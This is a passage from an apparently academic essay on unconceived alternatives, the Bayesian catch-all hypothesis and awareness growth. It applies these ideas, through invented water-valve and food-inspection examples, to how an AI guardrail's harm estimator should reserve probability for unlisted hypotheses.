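Ruhmkorff argues that even if Stanford is right about the scientists, his conclusion doesn't follow. The cases suggest that individual scientists are bad at noticing plausible rivals when such rivals exist, but they don't show that rivals usually exist. In his analogy, being bad at spotting tigers doesn't mean you are probably surrounded by them.

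The distinction greatly affects the size of the reserve. Suppose engineers in two towns fail to think of nine out of ten mechanisms that their standard theories leave out. If one valve in a hundred has such a mechanism in the first town, the engineers there will miss one at 0.9% of valves. If half the valves have one in the second town, the engineers there will miss one at 45%. The second town needs a reserve fifty times as large, even though its engineers overlook the same share of these mechanisms.

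Ruhmkorff also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. All three cases come from successive attempts to explain the same phenomena, so at most one of the theories could have survived to the present. More generally, Stanford can use only discarded theories, since nobody can yet identify the unconceived rivals to current ones. Realists can't cite current theories as successes either, because the two sides disagree about whether those theories have unconceived rivals. If plausible rivals are scarce, the same history could even favor current theories, because each past failure would have eliminated one of the few ways to be wrong.

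He doesn't claim that rivals *are* scarce, and he concedes that realists haven't shown it. He also concedes that full belief in a theory that has survived elimination seems to require some evidence of scarcity. In his later paper, he suggests that this evidence might come in the long run, if theories stayed stable despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives. He compares scientists to masons who begin a cathedral that they won't live to see finished. So the history shows that the reserve shouldn't be zero by default, but it does little to determine how large the reserve should be.

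### Larger communities and more cautious ones

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected in 2008 that a scientific community can do better than its individual members. Ruhmkorff adds that other scientists corrected all the oversights Stanford describes, and did so quickly by historical standards. Science is also far larger and better connected now than it was in Darwin's time. Ludwig Fahrbach, whose papers include *How the growth of science ends theory change*, has raised the related challenge that science since 1950 is distinctive enough to make comparisons with earlier periods doubtful.

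Stanford replied in 2015 that size and organization have also made science more conservative. Before the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs who could follow their own curiosity. Professional scientists then came to depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. After the Second World War, they also had to persuade panels of peers to fund particular projects before starting them. Large collaborations have since left junior researchers with less freedom to pursue their own ideas.

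To support this, Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even though the evidence in both was equally strong. He also cites data from the US National Institutes of Health. The median age at which researchers with a PhD first led their own grant there rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002, and the share of competitive awards going to researchers under 40 fell from more than half in 1980 to less than 17% in 2003. Finally, he cites models by Kevin Zollman in which a better-connected community agrees faster but is more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

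This evidence makes it hard to assume that modern science has solved the problem. But funding figures don't measure how many alternatives scientists think of, and a 42-year-old with a grant may be as inventive as a 36-year-old. Stanford admits that these changes are hard to weigh against the ones his critics stress. His conclusion that present communities are *more* vulnerable than past ones therefore seems stronger than his evidence supports. His more modest claim, that a community could search better than its predecessors and still be far from exhausting the alternatives, holds up better.

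### Theories that are mostly right

P. D. Magnus titled a 2006 paper *What's New about the New Induction?* Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, answers that the argument is new but has no new consequences. The argument combines the familiar worry that evidence doesn't single out one theory with an induction from history. In his view, realists can reply as they did to the pessimistic induction, by granting that scientists overlook alternatives but maintaining that parts of current theories are approximately true. He therefore calls Stanford's problem "something of a novel red herring".

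The difficulty is saying in advance which parts will last. Stanford argues that no realist has managed this, and that saving only some parts would be a Pyrrhic victory if nobody could tell which parts of present science to trust. Chakravartty proposes detailed causal knowledge as the test. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge and could manipulate charged things very systematically. That seems a good reason to expect negative charge to survive changes of theory.

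Chakravartty's defence may well work for physics, but it helps much less with estimating harm. In a town where a hose sits in a pesticide tank, the sound-pipes theory is right about the pipes and the valve, and engineers can test its claims by opening and closing parts of the system, but it is disastrously wrong about the effect of closing the valve in summer. When someone discovers a missing mechanism, a theory can keep nearly all of its content while the harm estimate rises from almost nothing to 90%.

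### Unconceived observations, methods and values

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, thinks the argument doesn't need an induction from history. A theory may look well confirmed relative to the rivals scientists have listed. Rowbottom asks what entitles a realist to assume it would still look well confirmed if the unlisted rivals were known. Without an answer, he says, it is reasonable to deny realism.

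This puts the burden of proof on the realist, whereas Stanford had said that the mere possibility of a rival isn't enough to create doubt. It is debatable who should carry the burden for scientific theories, but in a safety case it seems fair to put it on the developer, who claims that the risk is low. However, the challenge is the same for every estimator, good or bad, so no one can use it to decide how large the reserve should be.

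Rowbottom also extends the argument to things other than theories. The table pairs some of his examples with invented counterparts from the water supply.

| What nobody has conceived of | Rowbottom's example | Counterpart in the water supply |
|---|---|---|
| An observation | Archaeologists who have never heard of rabbits record ancient pictures of them as pictures of ducks | Engineers log a sign of backflow as a sensor fault |
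| A model | The predictive power of classical mechanics stayed unclear for over a century after Newton, until others had developed better models | The estimator has the right theory but never works out what it implies for this valve |
| A relevant condition | Newton's account of the tides seemed to explain more than it did, because nobody yet knew of Kelvin waves | A hose hangs in a tank |
| An experiment or method | Blind trials were possible for centuries before the first recorded one, in the late eighteenth century | Nobody thinks of putting dye in the nursery's tank to see whether it reaches the main |
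| A value | Astronomers could reasonably disagree about which of two models was more elegant | A different measure of simplicity gives the hose theory a higher prior |

Rowbottom uses "values" to mean the qualities that scientists look for in a theory, such as simplicity and scope, not moral values. These values matter here because the prior that Bengio and colleagues favour depends on the length of a theory's description, which can vary with the language used.

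A missing model is especially awkward for a harm estimator. The estimator may fail to work out that one of the explicit hypotheses predicts contamination. If that hypothesis is true, the catch-all is false, so the probability reserved for the catch-all doesn't cover the mistake. A developer would need a separate allowance for errors of calculation.

### The track record of an automated generator

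Ruhmkorff's later paper also argues that Stanford can't say where his argument applies. Stanford wants to cast doubt on some eliminations and leave others alone, so he needs a way to tell them apart. Whether the range of alternatives looks open-ended isn't a reliable sign, because Stanford's own cases are about scientists who wrongly thought they had covered the range. Another possible sign is a history of failure in the field, but it is unclear whether mistakes about heredity in the 1860s should count against modern genetics, which is a very different theory, or against chemistry.

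Stanford could answer by identifying features of scientific practice that accompanied past failures and checking whether they are still present. John Ioannidis did something like this for medical research, tracing unreliable findings to causes such as small samples and publication bias. Ruhmkorff finds this approach promising but says Stanford hasn't carried it out. The only common features Stanford has offered are that the theories concern fundamental parts of nature and that the scientists are human.

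An automated hypothesis generator lacks even that feature. LawZero's Explainer, for example, is neither a nineteenth-century biologist nor a scientific community. Premise 2 still applies to it, because elimination from an incomplete list is unsafe no matter who or what wrote the list. Premise 3 is a claim about a track record, so it can't be applied to a machine without evidence from the machine's own record.

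The human record is at best indirect evidence about a generator that learned from human writing, and it could point either way. The generator may leave out what human writers left out, but it may also combine facts about siphons, nurseries and water mains that no single engineer knows. Running a thousand copies of it wouldn't necessarily reproduce the advantages of a large community, because the copies are likely to share many blind spots. Godfrey-Smith himself warned that not just any increase in personnel would help.

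A developer could get more direct evidence from past valve closures with known outcomes. The generator would receive only what the engineers knew beforehand and list the ways the closure could contaminate the water. The developer would then check whether the list included what happened. The test should include ordinary closures as well as accidents. Accidents alone would show how often the generator misses a mechanism when contamination occurs, but not how often closures cause contamination, which is the same problem as with Stanford's sample.

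Harm estimation has an advantage over the history of science here, because engineers can often establish that a particular closure didn't contaminate the water, whereas nobody can certify that a current theory has no unconceived rival. But a harmless closure in January doesn't rule out a hose as a route for contamination. The developer would also have to make sure that the accidents weren't in the generator's training data, because reproducing a known cause is much easier than generating a new one. A good record on valves in one town would still be only indirect evidence about a chemical plant or the next version of the generator.

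## Why the catch-all has no likelihood of its own

A developer who had tested a hypothesis generator on past valve closures might reserve 1% probability for the catch-all before seeing any readings from the next valve. Once the readings arrive, the developer has to use Bayes' rule to update that 1% along with every other probability. This requires the probability of those readings if none of the explicit hypotheses is true, but "none of the above" doesn't predict any particular readings.

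### The missing term in Bayes' rule

With the catch-all $H_c$ included, the posterior of an explicit hypothesis becomes

$$P(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(D \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D \mid h_j) + P(H_c)\,P(D \mid H_c)}$$

The sum runs over the explicit hypotheses, whose priors now add up to one minus the reserve. Their likelihoods follow from what they claim, but the catch-all makes no specific claim from which to derive the last factor, $P(D \mid H_c)$. The lower this factor is, the higher the posteriors of the explicit hypotheses.

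Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, argued in 1990 that this factor is utterly intractable. The catch-all amounts to saying that some unconceived theory or other is true. Writing $u_k$ for those theories, its likelihood is an average over all of them:

$$P(D \mid H_c) = \sum_k P(u_k \mid H_c)\,P(D \mid u_k)$$

Some theories in the catch-all may entail the data and so have a likelihood of one, but the average likelihood across the catch-all also depends on how much weight each theory deserves. Salmon concluded that evaluating this average would mean trying "to guess the future history of science".

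A case from astronomy shows how much can depend on the likelihood guessed for the catch-all. In 1979 Jon Dorling reconstructed why astronomers kept Newtonian theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was negligible when the moon's acceleration didn't match their prediction. Mayo's *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996) gives his figures. The prior probability is 0.9 for Newtonian theory and 0.6 for the tidal assumption. With Mayo's illustrative value for the smallest likelihood, the observed acceleration has a probability of 0.02 if Newtonian theory is true and 0.0206 if it is false. The probability of the theory then falls only to 0.897, while that of the tidal assumption falls to 0.003.

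The figure of 0.0206 rests on the belief that no plausible rival to Newton would have led anyone to expect the anomaly. If the unconceived rivals had all predicted it with certainty, the same calculation would have given Newtonian theory a posterior probability of about 15%. Mayo objects that Dorling's numbers describe what an astronomer might have believed but don't show that the belief was warranted.

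### Comparing only the theories on the list

One response, which Abner Shimony proposed in 1970, is to keep the catch-all but refuse to calculate with it. Shimony thought the history of science gave good reason for modesty. As Salmon reports his view, serious hypotheses deserve some chance of success but fairly low priors, which leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all. Shimony didn't want to put a number on that prior. In a passage quoted in de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, he says that investigators set up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse" for each investigation and calculate probabilities only inside it.

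Results obtained this way depend on an assumption. Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), which reproduces a 1962 discussion among statisticians, gives the example of measuring the melting point of californium. Bayes' theorem will turn a thermometer reading into a probability distribution for the melting point, assuming californium has one. But it might pass straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually like glass.

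Salmon's own solution was to compare explicit theories in pairs. Every posterior has the same denominator, so dividing one by another removes it, and the catch-all goes with it:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)}$$

For the valve, the posterior probabilities of sound pipes, worn seals and a cracked main are in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1, however large the reserve is. Such ratios may be all a scientist needs to decide which theory to work on. Salmon agreed with the historian Thomas Kuhn that scientists always choose between rival theories rather than judging one in isolation. The last fraction in the formula, the ratio of the two likelihoods, is called the Bayes factor. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder defend it as a meaningful measure of evidence.

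A correct ranking of theories can leave out the most important thing about the evidence. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster pointed out that the wave theory of light couldn't explain why some gases absorb very precise colours from sunlight and leave dark lines in the spectrum. The particle theory he preferred couldn't explain them either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at this point. A ratio comparing only the wave and particle theories couldn't have shown that.

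Mayo thinks that dropping the catch-all's likelihood comes close to giving up Bayesianism. The ratio rule still needs priors for the two theories, and if those came from an earlier use of Bayes' theorem, that calculation needed a likelihood for the catch-all too. Salmon replies that priors can be estimates of how often similar hypotheses succeed. Mayo asks which hypotheses count as similar, and what counts as success. She has since raised a related objection to statisticians who use Bayes factors as tests. In *Error statistics, Bayes-factor Tests and the Fallacy of Non-exhaustive Alternatives* (2024), she points out that data can be much more probable under one hypothesis than under a chosen rival even though the first is poorly supported, because the two don't cover all the possibilities. Mayo (2025) describes the rules these statisticians use to classify a ratio as "strong" or "very strong"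 evidence.

The most damaging objection for a harm estimator is one Mayo takes from the philosopher John Earman, who asked how ratios could supply the probabilities that ordinary decision theory needs. The 7 to 2 to 1 ratio for the valve is compatible with a reserve of either 0.1% or 90%. The 2.27% estimate assumes that one of the three theories is true, but a guardrail must allow or block the closure even if none of them is.

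Ratios between theories don't even give a reliable ranking of actions. Closing one valve might be ten times as risky as closing another according to the listed theories, yet closing the second might actually be more dangerous because of a hose beyond it that none of those theories includes.

### Five positive tests

If the estimator must output a single probability of harm, someone has to assign the catch-all a likelihood by convention, which we can call a *stand-in likelihood*. An example from Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, two of the philosophers de Canson argues against, shows the effect of doing this.

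A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella, using strips that she assumes are perfect. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of testing positive. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive. The likelihood of this is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5 = 0.00032$ for a careless one, so if the two hypotheses were equally probable before the tests, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 visits. The inspector begins to suspect that the strips were contaminated, in which case every test would be positive whatever was in the food.

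How she should redistribute her probabilities once she has thought of the strips is a separate problem. Suppose she hasn't thought of them yet but began with a reserve of 1%, leaving 49.5% for each explicit hypothesis. The results then depend on the stand-in:

| Stand-in for the catch-all | Likelihood of five positives | Reserve afterwards | Overall chance that a sixth test is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
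| All 32 possible sequences of results are equally probable | 1/32 | 66% | 40% |
| Dishes test positive at some fixed but unknown rate, with every rate equally probable | 1/6 | 91% | 80% |
| The results were certain | 1 | 98% | 99% |

The 1/6 is the average of $p^5$ over every rate $p$ between zero and one. In the last column, the inspector also uses the stand-in to predict the next test. Without a catch-all, she would put the chance of a sixth positive at 20%.

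A short formula shows what is happening. Let $r_0$ be the reserve before the data and $r$ the reserve afterwards, let $\ell$ be the stand-in likelihood, and let $m$ be the average likelihood of the explicit hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{r_0}{1-r_0} \times \frac{\ell}{m}$$

Here $m$ is about 0.00016. A stand-in $\ell$ equal to $m$ would have left the reserve at 1%, and a smaller one would have reduced it. The same five tests are therefore compatible with any final reserve from zero to 98%, because the reserve depends on $\ell$, which is set by convention, as well as on $m$, which is set by the data. The odds between a careless kitchen and a careful one stay at 3.2 million to one whatever the value of $\ell$.

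Giving every sequence of results equal probability amounts to a definite hypothesis, that each dish tests positive with the toss of a fair coin, so it isn't a neutral stand-in for the catch-all. Norton argues more generally, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, that probabilities can range from belief to disbelief but can't express complete ignorance, because a low probability for one claim requires a high one for its denial. The inspector could use her own judgement instead of a rule, but that would be unstable. Rowbottom observes that, for theories in general, a person's probability for the evidence under the catch-all can jump when they think of a serious new rival. The inspector's probability would jump in this way if she thought of contaminated strips, even if she didn't test a sixth dish.

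Any of the three stand-ins in the table would have rightly led her to look for another explanation. But they give different predictions about what to expect next, and a guardrail depends on those predictions. Even the 99% in the last row is only the chance of another positive test. If the strips are contaminated, the kitchen may be clean and the next diner in no danger.

### How ordinary data shrink the reserve

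Suppose instead that the inspector tests ten dishes and all are negative. If the stand-in treats every sequence of results as equally probable, its likelihood is 1/1,024. The likelihoods under the explicit hypotheses are much higher, at 0.90 for a careful kitchen and 0.11 for a careless one, so the reserve falls from 1% to 0.002%. With the unknown-rate stand-in, it falls only to 0.18%.

But the strips might have been too old to react to anything. In that case all ten tests were certain to be negative, so the data fit this unconceived alternative slightly better than the hypothesis that the kitchen is careful. The inspector has become much more confident that her list is complete, although nothing she did could have revealed that the strips didn't work. A winter of clean closures would favor the hypothesis of a hose in the pesticide tank in the same way.

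The problem gets much worse as the number of possible outcomes grows, because a vague stand-in spreads its probability over all of them. Suppose the engineers take sixty independent pressure readings on a scale with 100 levels. Their only theory gives each reading a 99% chance of falling on one of ten expected levels and a 1% chance of falling on one of the other ninety, with equal probabilities within each group. The stand-in for the catch-all gives every level a 1% chance. Each reading in the expected range then favours the theory by 9.9 to one, and each reading outside it favours the catch-all by 90 to one.

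Suppose instead that fifteen of the sixty readings fall outside the range. Under the theory, the expected number is less than one, and the chance of exactly fifteen is less than one in $10^{16}$. Anyone who looked at the record would conclude that the theory was wrong. Yet the 45 readings inside the range outweigh the fifteen outside it, and the reserve falls from 50% to below one part in $10^{15}$. The reserve would grow only if about a third or more of the readings fell outside the range.

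Setting the catch-all's likelihood to one causes the opposite problem. Any theory that allows for chance gives a long record a tiny probability, so a catch-all that gives every record a probability of one eventually takes nearly all the posterior probability. Even if all sixty readings in a night were in the expected range, a 1% reserve for the catch-all would rise to almost 100%.

The engineers could have caught the bad theory without a catch-all by comparing the fifteen strange readings with the number the theory predicted. Mayo favours testing of this kind. On her account, a hypothesis has good support only if it has passed a severe test. Norton quotes her as defining a severe test as one that a hypothesis has a very low probability of passing if it is false. Since a hypothesis can be false in ways nobody has thought of, this definition may seem to bring the catch-all back. Mayo's answer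 is to divide an inquiry into narrower questions, each about one particular error, and to test for those errors.

This works quite well for the inspector. She can test one strip on a sample known to be infected and another on a sterile one. The two checks would expose a faulty batch whatever the cause, so she only needs to have thought of the wrong results a strip could give. The engineers have no equally safe way to check a summer closure.

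### Evidence about what the list leaves out

De Canson thinks that philosophers have given up on the catch-all too quickly. Her opponents argue that because nobody knows the catch-all's content, nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, so any probability for it is arbitrary. She denies that not knowing its content means we can't tell how it relates to the evidence. Her larger aim is to show that standard Bayesianism can represent awareness growth, which is coming to consider a possibility for the first time.

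In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. Knowing that the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can reasonably conclude that the book is probably something else, without being able to say what. A physicist impressed by the long list of abandoned theories could likewise be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory. Understanding a hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that someone can assign it a sensible probability. If the recipient knew nothing about the giver's taste, they would know what novels and poetry collections are but have no idea which was more likely.

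These examples refute the claim that nothing can be known about a catch-all, but they help less with its likelihood for a detailed set of data. The recipient has evidence about how the giver chooses books, which bears on "something else" as a class. However, they couldn't infer from the giver's liking for experiments how probable it was that the parcel would weigh 412 grams.

Perhaps an estimator should use coarser predictions for the catch-all. As an invented example, suppose inspectors had records of visits where both standard explanations proved false, and 30% of those visits had begun with five positives. The catch-all would then have a likelihood of 0.3, supported by some evidence, and the probability the inspector reserved for it would rise from 1% to 95%.

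The same approach would keep the reserve from shrinking much over the winter. If 90% of valves later found to have an unlisted mechanism had first gone through 100 winter closures without an incident, a clean winter would be nearly as probable under the catch-all as under sound pipes. With sound pipes as the only explicit hypothesis, a reserve of 1% would fall only to 0.9%. But the engineers would have to reduce a season of pressure readings to the single fact that nothing went wrong, losing any information in the details. They would also be relying on records of mechanisms that someone eventually found, which may have left different traces from mechanisms that no one has found.

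## Changing the probabilities when a new hypothesis is stated

When an engineer notices the hose in the pesticide tank, the estimator has to assign a probability to a new hypothesis. Noticing the hose is an example of awareness growth. Bayes' rule is for updating probabilities on new evidence, but a new hypothesis isn't evidence, so philosophers and economists have proposed extra rules for this case.

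### Why conditioning cannot add a hypothesis

A Bayesian assigns probabilities to an *algebra* of propositions, a collection that, for any members A and B, also includes "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". *Conditioning*, or updating by Bayes' rule, changes the probabilities but doesn't add propositions to the collection. If the hose theory isn't in the algebra, it has no probability, so conditioning on the evidence can't make it more probable.

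Adding it by hand doesn't help if the listed theories already hold all the probability, because only zero is left. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives a short proof that conditioning never lifts a probability of zero, which amounts to this:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)} = 0$$

A physicist who had divided all her probability among older theories would have had to give general relativity a probability of zero when Einstein published it, and no later observation could have raised it.

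One way to avoid this problem is to imagine a reasoner who gave every possible theory a probability at the outset, including theories nobody has conceived of, so that no hypothesis would be new to her. LawZero's infinite list of causal models is similar in principle, but a working system would still have to add hypotheses that its Explainer had left out.

### Shaving a hypothesis off the catch-all

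When someone states a new hypothesis, the most direct way to use the reserve is to split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The new hypothesis's prior comes out of the reserve, so the older explicit hypotheses keep theirs. The philosopher John Earman discussed this method in 1992 and called it *shaving off*. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) quotes his description of the catch-all as "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories".

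In an invented case, a household in another town complained of foul water after a valve closure. The engineers had two explanations, worn seals with a prior of 0.6 and a cracked main with a prior of 0.3, and kept a reserve of 0.1. Only one house complained, though dirt from a seal or a crack would usually reach several. The engineers put the likelihood of a single complaint at 0.2 for worn seals and 0.1 for a cracked main, so the two explanations ended up with 80% and 20% of the explicit probability.

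Later, someone suggests that a garden hose siphoned dirty water into that one house's supply. The engineers give this hypothesis a probability of 0.04, which they take from the original reserve. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a single complaint is 0.8.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Share of explicit prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Share after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
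| Worn seals | 0.60 | 64% | 0.2 | 0.120 | 66% |
| Cracked main | 0.30 | 32% | 0.1 | 0.030 | 16% |
| Hose | 0.04 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.032 | 18% |
| Catch-all | 0.06 | – | unknown | unknown | – |

The hose's probability among the three explicit hypotheses rises from about 4% to about 18%, although the engineers have taken no new readings. Ordinary conditioning couldn't have produced this rise, because they had already conditioned on the complaint before anyone thought of the hose. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

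The change matters if the engineers want to close the valve again. The town has since repaired the seals and the main, so a second closure has a 1% chance of causing contamination if the seals were to blame, and 5% if the main was. If a hose was to blame, it is still there, so the chance is 90%. Adding the hose hypothesis raises the harm estimate, averaged over the explicit hypotheses, from 1.8% to 17%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would now block a second closure that it would have allowed the day before the hose was suggested.

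### Vocal, silent and hybrid open-mindedness

The table leaves the catch-all's likelihood blank. Wenmackers and Romeijn think neither its prior nor its likelihood should have a definite value, and their *open-minded Bayesianism* includes different ways of working without such values.

The *vocal* version writes symbols where the numbers would be, $\tau$ for the catch-all's prior and $x$ for its likelihood. With $P(H_i \mid L)$ for the prior of an explicit hypothesis given that the truth is on the list $L$, its posterior is

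$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,P(H_i \mid L)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{(1-\tau)\sum_j P(H_j \mid L)\,P(E \mid H_j) + \tau x}$$

Before anyone thinks of the hose, the posterior probability of worn seals is $0.12/(0.15 + 0.1x)$. This formula fixes $\tau$ at 0.1, which the notation permits but Wenmackers and Romeijn don't recommend. Even so, the posterior could still be anywhere from 48% to 80%, depending on $x$. Worn seals are still four times as probable as a cracked main, because the unknown terms cancel in the ratio.

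Splitting the catch-all also has to leave its total contribution unchanged. If the newcomer takes a prior $p$, and $\tau'$ and $x'$ belong to the smaller catch-all, then

$$\tau x = p\,P(E \mid H_{\text{new}}) + \tau' x'$$

Here this means $0.1x = 0.032 + 0.06x'$, so $x$ must be at least 0.32. An estimator that used a stand-in likelihood of 0.1 would have given worn seals an overall probability of 75%. Now that someone has stated the hose hypothesis, the estimator can justify at most 66%. Shaving off doesn't change the priors of the old hypotheses, but it can lower their posteriors.

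The *silent* version drops the symbols and states every probability on the condition that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis is added, the reasoner assigns it a posterior $q$ and multiplies the posteriors of the others by $1-q$. With $q = 0.176$ this reproduces the last column of the table. But the rule would equally allow 0.01 or 0.6, and Wenmackers and Romeijn themselves worry that so much freedom leaves the old evidence without any clear effect. Asking for a prior instead of a posterior doesn't remove the freedom, because, as de Heide (2021) points out in *Bayesian learning*, one can almost always work backwards from the posterior one wants to a prior that yields it.

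Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a *hybrid*. The reasoner works silently most of the time. When someone states a new hypothesis, she takes its prior from the catch-all, rescales the other priors, applies the old evidence to all of them, and goes back to working silently. In de Heide's statement of the rule, the rescaling is

$$P(H_i \mid L') = \left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\tau'}\right) P(H_i \mid L)$$

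where $L'$ is the longer list. For worn seals this gives $(1 - 0.04/0.94) \times 2/3$, or 64%, as in the table.

Choosing the new prior after seeing the evidence looks suspicious. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that base rates and other objective information can still determine it. The engineers, for example, could use records of how often hoses have contaminated water elsewhere. Wenmackers and Romeijn also accept that the resulting probabilities can guide belief only on the supposition that the truth is on the current list. That may be enough for a scientist, but the 17% estimate for the second closure, like the original 2.27%, leaves out the possibility that the truth is not on the list.

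### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) reached a similar rule without a catch-all in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In their model, a *state* specifies the consequence of every available act. If the town can close a valve or leave it open, and the only consequences are clean and contaminated water, there are four states. Once the engineers realise that dry hydrants could let a house burn down, there are three consequences and nine states. If they realise instead that they could close the valve halfway, there are three acts and eight states, because each of the original four splits in two.

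When a new consequence creates extra states, these take their probability from the old ones in proportion. For any two old states $s$ and $t$ with probabilities above zero,

$$\frac{P'(s)}{P'(t)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}$$

If the decision maker later rules out the new states, conditioning restores her old probabilities, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about choice. At each level of awareness she maximises expected utility, and her ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which acts she has thought of. The axioms don't determine how much probability the new states receive.

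Reverse Bayesianism can include harms that no one had listed. Shaving off doesn't cover these, because Wenmackers and Romeijn deal only with new hypotheses about a fixed range of possible data, and a burning house may be a kind of outcome the engineers had never included. Reverse Bayesianism also covers cases where people know both the act and the consequence but give the link between them no probability. Karni and Vierø take an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. To keep ants out of hospital beds, doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water, where the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever then bred.

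But the doctors needed a probability for that link before anyone discovered it. Reverse Bayesianism is a method for assigning probability to a danger after it is discovered, and it reserves none in advance. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) presents a later version in which discovering a new consequence can rule out states that the decision maker had thought possible.

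### When the old ratios should change

Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules and reverse Bayesianism all preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that rationality doesn't always require this, and Romanovskiy bases two further counterexamples on one of theirs. Preserving the ratios becomes a problem when a new possibility affects what the old evidence meant.

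After steady pressure readings in the first town, the probabilities of sound pipes, worn seals and a cracked main were in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. Suppose an engineer now thinks of an automatic regulator upstream, which would keep the pressure steady whatever the state of the pipes. The engineers think there is a 50% chance that one exists, regardless of the pipes' condition, and that it would make steady readings 90% probable under every theory. Averaging the cases with and without a regulator raises the likelihoods of steady readings from 0.42, 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.66, 0.55 and 0.525. The posteriors become 55%, 27.5% and 17.5%, and the estimated harm from closing the valve rises from 2.27% to 3.83%. Sound pipes are now only about three times as probable as a cracked main, instead of seven times. Keeping the old ratio would be a mistake, because the steady readings may be very weak evidence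 about the pipes.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general form of reverse Bayesianism that the philosopher Richard Bradley endorses, and argues that no plausible restriction of the principle gives the right results. Part of the difficulty is that the outcome depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose engineers suspect either a leaking sewer or a brewery, at 50% each. The brewery is the only business they know of on the street, so "a business did it" also has a probability of 50%. Then someone wonders whether the street also has a plant nursery. If the brewery and "a business did it" must both stay as probable as the sewer, the nursery must have a probability of zero.

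Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. The reasoner first revises her view of what is possible, then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities. In the street example, the engineers would first decide that "a business did it" now covers more than the brewery, then choose which ratio to keep.

We can treat the regulator example similarly. The three theories of the pipes tacitly assumed that there was no regulator. If we include that assumption in each theory, their probabilities are still in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1, and "cracked main with a regulator" is a new hypothesis. This fits Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach, because they define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the data. The rule then still holds, but it no longer applies to the engineers' question, which was whether the main is cracked.

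De Canson describes awareness growth as finer discernment, in which the reasoner draws a distinction inside a possibility she already had. The recipient of the wrapped book may come to distinguish paperbacks from hardbacks, which divides every kind of book, or prose poems from verse, which divides only poetry. Coming to think of short stories divides "something else". For de Canson, these are all the same operation. Likewise, thinking of the regulator divides each theory of the pipes, and thinking of the hose divides the catch-all.

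This is an attractive way to represent awareness growth, but it doesn't determine what the new probabilities should be. If each divided possibility had to keep its old total, adding the regulator would leave the ratio at 7 to 2 to 1, and the hose's probability couldn't exceed the catch-all's old probability, which was 6.25% for an estimator with a stand-in of 0.1. In both cases the engineers need to recalculate the likelihood of the old evidence.

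Romanovskiy holds that keeping the ratios is a sensible default with exceptions. It is the smallest change that accommodates the new hypothesis, much as conditioning is the smallest change that takes account of new evidence. Philosophers dispute how far this analogy extends. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examines whether the arguments for conditioning can support a rule for awareness growth, and de Canson lists him among those who reject the ratio rule. The rule still seems a reasonable default for an estimator, provided there is a check on whether the new hypothesis changes the likelihoods of the older ones.

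### Shares that are too small, and hypotheses that fit too well

Earman worried that shaving off would give successive theories smaller and smaller priors, until a new one had hardly any chance. If each new theory takes 40% of what is left in a reserve of 0.1, the first gets 0.04 and the eleventh about 0.00024. If the hose hypothesis had come eleventh, it would have ended with about 0.1% of the explicit probability instead of 18%, even if the evidence had refuted the ten before it. The guardrail would then have allowed the second closure.

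Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the worry doesn't arise as long as the catch-all's prior has no definite value, and that we can think of this prior as very close to 1. They concede that the worry returns once somebody gives the prior a number. An estimator who reserves a numerical probability for the catch-all therefore can't use their reply.

De Heide warns of the opposite danger, that new hypotheses will gain too much probability. People often write a new hypothesis after seeing the data, so it can fit them suspiciously well. In de Heide's scenario, the true hypothesis, a fair coin, is already on the list, but new hypotheses keep being added. Each fits the past tosses perfectly, with a likelihood of one, but predicts the next toss badly. After 20 tosses, the fair coin's likelihood is about one in a million, so one of the new hypotheses with a prior of only 0.001 would be about a thousand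 times as probable. De Heide proves that if new hypotheses are added endlessly, the hybrid rule can fail to converge on the correct predictions, even though the true hypothesis is on the list. If the additions eventually stop, the usual guarantee of convergence applies again.

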